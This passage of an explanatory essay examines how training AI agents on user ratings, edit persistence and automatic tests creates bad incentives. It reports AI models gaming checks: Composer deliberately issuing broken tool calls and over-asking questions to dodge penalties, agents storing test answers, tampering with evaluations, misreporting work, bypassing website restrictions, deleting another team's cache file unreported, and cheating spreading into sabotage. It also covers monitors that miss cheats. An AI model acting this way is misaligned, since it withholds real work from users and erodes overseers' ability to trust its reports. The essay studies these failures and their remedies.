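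Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three combinations of task and reward, but provided the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but they had also switched to a newer model and changed the prompt, and they didn't repeat the study with people. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems fragile. The original study's first author told them that withholding the full story reflected earlier research in which human judges couldn't read all of it either.

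Carroll, who had co-led the experiments with simulated users and cited the human study as support, later found serious faults in it. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products.

The corrected experiment suggests that the incentive matters most when the chatbot or its judge lacks the information needed to check an answer, because sounding right may then be the only way to win approval. When both have that information, being right is a good way to win approval. Users can better judge an answer about a contract they have read than an answer about whether their booking went through.

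### What people rate highly in real conversations

More recent evidence comes from actual users. Anthropic's Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. They looked for three things:

- *Distorted beliefs.* The chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them.
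- *Borrowed value judgments.* It might declare a user's partner "toxic" without asking what the user wants from the relationship.
- *Actions that don't reflect the user's values.* It might write every message in a courtship, which the user then sends word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

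The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a message that the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

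This difference fits the booking example, where the user gives a false confirmation a good rating before finding out that it is false. The method partly explains the difference, though, because the classifiers often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

The study can't show that users preferred the worrying answers to better ones, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. People who want reassurance may simply rate replies more generously. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just that people give more thumbs-up when discussing relationships than when discussing code. Sharma and colleagues also cite experimental evidence from Cheng and colleagues (2025) that talking to a sycophantic model about a personal conflict made people less willing to repair the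 relationship.

Training a chatbot on user ratings doesn't always make it harmful, because companies usually combine ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model therefore favoured such replies less than the raw ratings would suggest, but it offered little protection against them. OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that giving raw ratings more weight could remove even this neutrality.

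Developers have nevertheless kept looking for ways to learn from real users, including users of coding tools. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes two methods for chatbots. The first uses a person's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply. A message like "the theatre has no booking in my name" identifies the false claim, which a thumbs-down can't do. The second uses a reward model that takes the person's long-term history into account. This could help a chatbot remember that someone prefers blunt criticism, but it also supplies the kind of personal information that the simulated therapist used to decide whom to mislead.

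## A coding assistant rewarded when its edits last

Programmers build on an assistant's code, rewrite it, or paste in the error message it produced, and these reactions are more informative than a thumbs-up. Cursor, a programming tool, uses them to train Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but the work described here came out under the old name.

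### Training on live use

Composer does most of its learning in simulation. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it practises on a large set of coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. However, it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor also trains the model on live use:

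1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, to catch any serious decline.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

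A cycle takes about five hours, so users are reacting to nearly the same model that the algorithm is adjusting. With older data, training could keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped helping.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines. If 80% of edits had persisted before and the change is relative, the new figure would be just under 82%. They also don't give the reward formula. If the reward included persistence, the rise in persistence is weak evidence of better code, just as good thumbs ratings were weak evidence that the GPT-4o update was better, because OpenAI had partly trained it on those ratings.

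### What persistence measures

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the software around the model. It also uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

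Clicking "accept" takes a second, and users often do it before anyone has run the code. By the time an edit has lasted a day, the user may have run the program, tested it or shown it to a colleague. A flattering explanation might persuade the user to accept an edit, but it won't stop the program from crashing. Users also have a reason to remove bad code, since they have to work around it if they keep it.

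An early study of the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot seems to support measuring whether developers accept suggestions rather than whether the suggestions last. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched usage data to survey answers from about 2,000 developers. The share of suggestions that developers accepted predicted how productive they felt better than any measure of whether the suggestions stayed in the code. But the correlation was only 0.24, and the study tracked suggestions for at most ten minutes, which leaves little time for a bug to appear. How productive developers feel is also a doubtful measure of whether their code works.

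A more serious weakness of persistence is that code can last because nobody has looked at it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log. In vibe coding, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's output survived into commits, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Yet vibe coding introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the joint work, so a company that ranked the two styles by persistence would put the less secure one first. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival may reflect less scrutiny.

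Defects can persist along with the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on 302,600 commits by Cursor and four other assistants. Of the problems they traced from these commits, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Most of the problems they found were minor matters of style and structure, but some broke programs. For example, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the resulting error stayed in Intel's librealsense project for more than three weeks.

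Good code can also disappear, for instance because the user drops a feature. Researchers who study survival have to decide how long to follow the code, whether a renamed variable counts as a change, and how to treat lines that change together. The last choice greatly affected the results of *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which compared code by Devin, an autonomous agent, with human code in 22 ways across projects. In 15 of the comparisons, people changed Devin's code significantly sooner when each line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 still showed this once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Cursor's A/B tests avoid part of the problem because random assignment gives both versions similar projects, but Cursor still has to choose the interval and define a change.

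Many requests produce no edit. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users asked for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts) more often than they asked for new code (12.1%). Only the users' replies can show whether an explanation helped.

### Failing on purpose

Composer works through tool calls, which are structured commands for reading files, editing them or using the terminal. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

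Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, while a discarded example counts as zero. If the chance of success is p, trying earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is below zero whenever p is below one half, so failing on purpose beats trying. The table shows what happens with 100 invented requests, 60 of them easy with a 90% chance of success and 40 hard with a 30% chance:

| | Tries everything | Breaks the call on hard requests |
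|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 66 | 54 |
| Success rate in the training data | 66% | 90% |
| Total reward if Cursor discards broken calls | 32 | 48 |
| Total reward if broken calls count as failures | 32 | 8 |

Twelve users lose a result they would otherwise have had, while the recorded success rate rises. The booking assistant in the previous section could raise its completion rate in much the same way, by talking people out of requests that the company then excluded from the count.

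The cutoff can differ from one half. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward, so they reinforce only better-than-average attempts. Leaving an example out then has the same effect as scoring it as average. If the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks that count, its average reward is 0.4, and it benefits from failing on purpose on any task where its chance of success is below 70%. As the model skips more hard tasks, the average rises and so does the cutoff.

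Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. A broken call then scores −1, and attempting the task can't score lower. In a long session, though, one bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the mistake occurred and sees how this changes the model's choice of words and commands. It then trains the model to make the same choice without the hint.

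### When silence should score zero

A score of zero for doing nothing is sometimes exactly right. Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, tries to predict the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and often there isn't enough information to make a useful guess. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach the model to keep quiet in such cases. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

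0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. To set any other threshold t, a designer can give a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain present these figures as an illustration, since Tab's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of showing others elsewhere in the code.

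The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, giving them about as much help with 210 fewer interruptions.

A reward of zero for making no suggestion suits Tab because the user hasn't asked it for anything. But someone who asks Composer to fix a login page and gets a broken tool call is worse off because they waited for nothing.

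### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, an incentive to edit never replaced the incentive to ask. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how.

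Cursor couldn't penalise every question, since some prevent mistakes. One solution in principle is to value a question by how much the answer improves the edit that follows. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for success and −1 for failure, and loses 0.2 points for each question because it interrupts the user. If someone writes "remove the old accounts", they could mean delete or archive them. If asking raises the agent's chance of success from 40% to 90%, the expected reward rises by 1, well above the 0.2 lost by asking. If the task is to find an obscure bug that the user can't explain either, asking might raise the chance from 40% to 42%, a gain of only 0.04. Under Composer's flawed reward, asking avoided a penalty in both cases.

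A company also needs to notice when it has overcorrected. For Composer 2, Cursor separately tested how the model handled ambiguous prompts and whether it edited code when the user had only asked a question.

### Why assistants rush

Coding agents more often ask too few questions than too many. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, even though some worked alone for almost an hour. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and objected to their output in another 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failure. An earlier question might have prevented some of these objections.

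In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trace the habit to training that rewards each reply separately. In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. CollabLLM first asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness scores the first reply higher because it looks more complete. A strict test of the code gives both replies zero, because the first solution is wrong and the second reply has none. Neither reward teaches the model to ask, even though asking leads to a correct program a few turns later.

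Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by the conversation it is likely to lead to. During training, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation after each candidate reply. The reward is the average of this score over the simulated continuations:

score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference solution. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its strength. An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A question can earn a high reward only if the rest of the conversation makes up for the extra text.

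In simulated tests, CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best comparison model. It started from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so its absolute results were modest. On programming tasks, the original model's code passed its tests 9.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% when the model was instructed to ask questions and 14.0% for the best version of CollabLLM.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the original model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. The study supports the idea that good questions can save time overall. But the participants wrote prose, had to take at least eight turns,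 and judged the quality of their own documents, so the results may not carry over to code.

The interactivity term also brings back some of the problems of an engagement metric. It rewards a conversation for seeming engaging to a judge, even if the extra exchange doesn't improve the result. The length penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

CollabLLM sometimes asks when it should answer. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear:

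| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Original Llama model | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

If wrong guesses and needless questions count as equally bad, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often than the original model only when at least a third of the questions it is asked are ambiguous. A lower share would be enough if wrong guesses did more harm, as they usually do when an agent is about to delete something.

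Rewarding speed can make rushing worse. The telephone restaurant guide described earlier lost one point per turn, which could make giving up early more profitable than a long success. Composer 2's simulated training uses a gentler penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the model's text, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, one more unit of work adds 1 to the penalty at the beginning but only 0.1 after 99 units. The model therefore has a strong incentive to be quick with easy requests and a weaker one to cut short a difficult repair. It can still gain by skipping a check if nothing else in the reward penalizes the mistakes the check would have caught.

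### Choosing better questions

Later work has tried to keep the benefit of asking users questions while asking fewer unnecessary ones. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from descriptions of software bugs and found that an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages seemed to matter most, although the ranking of the kinds of information was uncertain. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions relevant to the repair that the user could probably answer. "What does the error message say?" meets both conditions, whereas few users could describe the internal state of a cache.

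With CLARITI's questions, the agent solved 36.8% of the incomplete tasks, about as many as it solved with GPT-5's. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. More questions often didn't help further and sometimes made the result worse, because they filled the agent's context with irrelevant information. A language model with access to the full description played the user, and real users might give less complete answers.

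*CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. It chooses each question based on the user's previous answers, or stops asking. In tests with four coding agents, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the other methods compared.

### Are real users harder to cheat?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users need working software and complain when they don't get it, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

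Part of this argument is well supported. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models can sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and then try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes that difference between training and use. In simulated tasks, Composer 2.5 recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to discover this. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Naman Jain reports that live tests catch output that an automatic grader marks as correct but that feels worse to developers.

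The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, reaches a similar but more cautious view in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It considers users the most faithful judges of whether an agent did what they wanted, and relatively hard to fool because they care about practical results. But it expects Goodhart's law to apply to users' feedback as to any other reward signal.

Cursor's two cases show the limits of relying on users. People who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance couldn't lower the reward. Cursor detected the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate. In both cases the hack worked until engineers changed how they calculated the reward. Users' complaints make cheating harder only if they affect the reward or reach someone who can change it.

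Users also can't complain about defects they haven't noticed. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it had made the librealsense mistake, the code could have earned a good score for persistence and influenced about a hundred five-hour training cycles before the maintainer fixed it. A simulated test that ran the affected line would have found the error immediately. Live training is therefore better at finding failures that frustrate people right away, while automatic tests are better at finding known kinds of defects that users overlook. Live training also exposes customers to each new hack until somebody catches it.

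Cursor expects agents to work for hours before they return to the user. It thinks feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This should help with failures that are visible in the finished program. But users will have more code to review at once, and may keep more of it without reading it. Cursor could check for this by having engineers review a random sample of the edits that lasted and comparing defect rates in long and short sessions.

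## Agents scored on whether the task passes a check

Much of a coding agent's training needs no users. The developer gives the model a programming task and a set of tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and check whether it produces the expected results. If the tests pass, the attempt earns a reward. Companies use similar tests to evaluate finished models, and customers use them to decide whether to accept an agent's work.

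A test's result doesn't depend on what the agent says about its code. A program that crashes will fail however confidently the agent describes it. Likewise, the booking assistant's lie would have earned no reward if the theatre's own records had decided the score. Automatic checks remove the reward for flattery, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

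Suppose a user wants a function that splits a bill equally among a group, in whole cents. There are two tests. Splitting $9.00 among three people should give three shares of $3.00, and splitting $10.00 among four should give four shares of $2.50. Here are three programs an agent might write:

| What the program does | Passes both tests | $10.00 among three people |
|---|---|---|
| Divides and drops any fraction of a cent | Yes | $3.33, $3.33, $3.33 (a cent short) |
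| Stores the two expected answers and nothing else | Yes | No answer |
| Divides and hands out the leftover cents | Yes | $3.34, $3.33, $3.33 |

The tests give all three programs the same score, even though the one that drops fractions contains an honest mistake and the one with stored answers is a case of reward hacking.

Suppose the model attempts this task eight times during training. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the average. If two attempts are correct, two are fakes that store the answers, and four fail, the average is 0.5. The correct programs and the fakes each score 0.5 above it, so training reinforces both equally. If the task is too hard for the model, so that seven honest attempts fail and one fake passes, the average falls to 0.125. The fake scores 0.875 above it and each honest attempt scores 0.125 below it, so training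 reinforces only the fake.

A better test, splitting $10.00 among three people, would expose both bad programs. But if it required $3.34 for the first person, it would also reject a correct program that gives the extra cent to the last. A more careful check would generate random bills and require only that the shares add up to the total and differ by no more than a cent. The program that drops fractions gets a random three-person bill right one time in three, so its chance of passing ten such bills is 1 in 59,049. Even this check wouldn't show whether the user wanted the tip included.

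### Leftovers in Cursor's exercises

Adding more tests doesn't always solve the problem, because the task itself can be flawed. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of them, an agent deletes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and earns a reward if the program's original tests pass again.

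As Composer became more capable, it found ways to avoid rebuilding some of the deleted code. In one case it recovered the definition of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another it reconstructed the interface of an outside software library from compiled code. Because the tests check whether the feature works, code produced this way may still have passed.

These cases resemble what NIST, the American standards agency, calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information that the designers didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't exist in the real situation. When a customer orders a new feature, there is no old copy to find, so a model that has practised searching for one has practised the wrong skill, though the search would be right for an engineer who had lost a file.

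### How often agents cheat

A comparison of 20 models comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets the stated goal by defeating its purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios:

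| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

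The estimates are rough: the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7 is too large to be luck. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will cheat at a particular firm, where the tasks may make cheating more or less likely.

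In 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in more than 30% of its runs on one set of tasks. Those tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the two figures don't show a trend. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. This seems to conflict with Gray Swan's results, in which some of the most capable models cheated least. Both could be right if developers have trained their best models not to use crude cheats, while the remaining cheats have become more sophisticated.

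Elaborate cheats are also easier to miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to check each run for steps that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If a monitor raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 4% means a true rate of 5% when it catches four out of five cheats, and 20% when it catches only one in five.

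*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in realistic coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a reader's judgment. The benchmark can also test whether a warning about one kind of cheating prevents other kinds that the warning doesn't mention. Detection is reliable for the planted loopholes, but the program could miss an agent's use of a loophole nobody planted.

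### Saying that a task is finished

Most users read the agent's closing message rather than the test results line by line, and that message can be false even if nothing is wrong with the tests.

The 2025 experiment *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four leading models on a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. Some versions of the task were impossible. The agents often tampered with the evaluation to pass, sometimes against an explicit instruction, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failure. This behaviour is consistent with the bill example, in which only a fake can pass when the task is too hard.

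However, a company that relied on asking its agents whether they had followed the rules would miss many violations. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

Sometimes an agent gives a false impression by leaving something out. In one Gray Swan scenario described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that programmers reuse to save time. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent would have passed a check of free space, and the other team would have learned about the deletion when its work stopped.

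Stopping early is harder to detect because the agent does nothing forbidden. If a user asks for a bill splitter that handles tips, discounts and several currencies, but the tests cover only tips, an agent can pass them and stop without handling discounts or currencies. Pressure to economise makes this more likely. Xu and colleagues found this effect on hard repairs in simulated software work when the supervising model was told to get results cheaply.

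The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also provides some evidence of deception outside benchmarks. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring that looked beyond the agent's closing message could have caught every case in the catalogue.

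The proportions look different in users' own complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of them and destructive actions for 17.2%, compared with 6.0% for reward hacking, 2.4% for faked metrics and 1.2% for tampering with tests. Faked results could still be common, because people notice a deleted folder right away but may never discover that a test passed for the wrong reason.

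### Working around a restriction

An agent can also do what the user wanted by means that the user or someone else had forbidden. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Two of the four kinds of behaviour it lists involved getting around a restriction or limit instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

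A check on the final result gives an agent no reason to stop when it meets a restriction. If the task is to obtain a document and the website refuses access, an agent that reports the refusal fails the check, and one that gets the document anyway passes. To reverse these scores, the developer has to record what the agent did and count a justified stop as a good result. The evaluator also needs to know whether the restriction was real, because an agent rewarded for every stop could avoid difficult work by claiming that it had met a restriction.

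The company can also take the decision away from the agent. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access during internal evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's earlier response to its security incidents, describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent gains nothing by trying to escape, provided that the classifier recognises the attempt.

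### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published evidence that learning to cheat on tests can lead a model to more dangerous behaviour. They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could pass that way. According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ones, including by cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage research.

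Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Stopping the cheating prevented this, as did more varied safety training. The most surprising remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to break rules in general only when cheating is against the rules.

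This remedy, called inoculation prompting, protects against the wider effects, but it doesn't help a customer whose bill splitter contains stored answers, so developers still need to reduce the cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation prompting with two ways of punishing detected cheats. The paper used a small model whose training tasks let it either overwrite coding tests or earn rewards by flattering people in medical conversations. The best remedies brought performance close to that of a model trained without the loopholes.

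The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often the developer detects it. Suppose a task is impossible, and an agent scores 0 for an honest failure, 1 for an undetected cheat and −F for a detected one. If the chance of detection is d, the expected score from cheating is (1 − d) − dF, which is below zero only when F exceeds (1 − d)/d. The penalty must therefore be above 1 if the chance of detection is 50%, and above 9 if it is 10%. If detected cheats merely score zero, the agent still has a reason to cheat, because the worst outcome is the same as an honest failure.

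Agents can pick up cheating from each other as well, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
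| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A new problem and an empty record, after an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% |
| A new problem and an empty record, after an empty record on the earlier problem | 32% |

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models that rarely cheat alone can therefore cheat often in a team, which a benchmark of single agents would not show. As an easy precaution, a company that runs teams of agents could delete rejected cheats from the shared record, since other agents can still copy cheats that are only marked as rejected.

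### Why checks are still worth using

Anyone can read a test, find the missing case and add it. The company can then run the new test on every program it has stored and learn which past successes were false. With thumbs-up ratings, it would have to find the same users and ask them to reconsider. The repair also lasts, because once the random bills are part of the tests, no later model can earn a reward by storing two answers. Under a rating system, each new group of users can fall for the same flattery.

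Gray Swan's results are further evidence that developers can reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. These comparisons don't show which changes in training made the difference, and Flash may cheat more because it is a smaller model. But if training on checks made cheating unavoidable, models from companies that all train this way probably wouldn't range from 0.8% to 62.8%. This counts against the strongest reading of Wang and Huang, who prove that some distortion is inevitable under their assumptions, though that distortion may be small.

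However, the developer has to hide some checks from the agent, because an agent can't store answers to tests it has never seen. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data. A firm could similarly let an agent run one set of tests while it works and judge the result with another. If the agent passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the visible score probably overstates how well the code works.

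### From finished tasks to released software

Code that solves its task without gaming the check may still be of little use to the firm. Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with AI, and a year later each submits twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes). If the share of changes that the company later reverses hasn't risen, that is some evidence that the extra changes aren't mostly junk.

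The evidence would be incomplete, though, because reversals, like Cursor's measure of whether edits last, miss problems that nobody notices. Even if the share of changes reversed stays constant, doubling output doubles the number of reversals. If a developer used to make 100 changes a year and the company reversed 3, it now reverses 6 out of 200, and somebody has to deal with each of them. The order to double output also gives developers a reason to raise the number of pull requests for its own sake, such as by splitting one large change into two small ones. This may make the code easier to review but adds nothing to the product.

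The company could also count its software releases. If coding activity doubles but releases rise by only a quarter, each release involves 1.6 times as much coding activity as before.

Several things could explain such a gap between activity and releases. Each release might contain more improvements, or the extra code might be waiting for people to review and test it. Developers might also be using AI for low-value work that they used to skip because it took too long. Better automatic tests would help with the backlog of untested code, but they can't show whether anyone wanted the feature. To find that out, the firm needs to look at what customers do after the release, such as whether they use a new feature again or stop reporting the problem it was supposed to fix.

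## Customer service agents paid for each resolved conversation

Fin is an AI agent that answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone, and its standard price is $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. Intercom, a customer service software company, launched Fin in 2023 and later renamed itself Fin. Salesforce (2026), a much larger software company, completed its purchase of the firm in September 2026.

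Under outcome-based pricing like Fin's, the bill depends on a completion metric. In a survey of 830 enterprise software decision makers in the first half of 2026, 18.7% reported using such pricing, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* A buyer, such as a shop or bank, pays a vendor for an agent that handles customers' problems. Often only the customer knows whether the problem is solved, but the customer is not a party to the contract.

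### What Fin counts as a resolution

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* distinguishes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. When Fin runs on another company's help desk software, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution, according to Fin. The buyer also pays when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. Fin reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

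Confirmation isn't perfect evidence either, since people also say "ok thanks" to get out of a conversation that is going nowhere.

The buyer pays $0.99 if the customer never replies to an answer from Fin, but nothing if the customer never replies to a clarifying question. This protects buyers from paying for unfinished conversations, but it also gives the vendor a reason to prefer that Fin guess rather than ask. Guessing instead of asking is already a common fault in coding agents.

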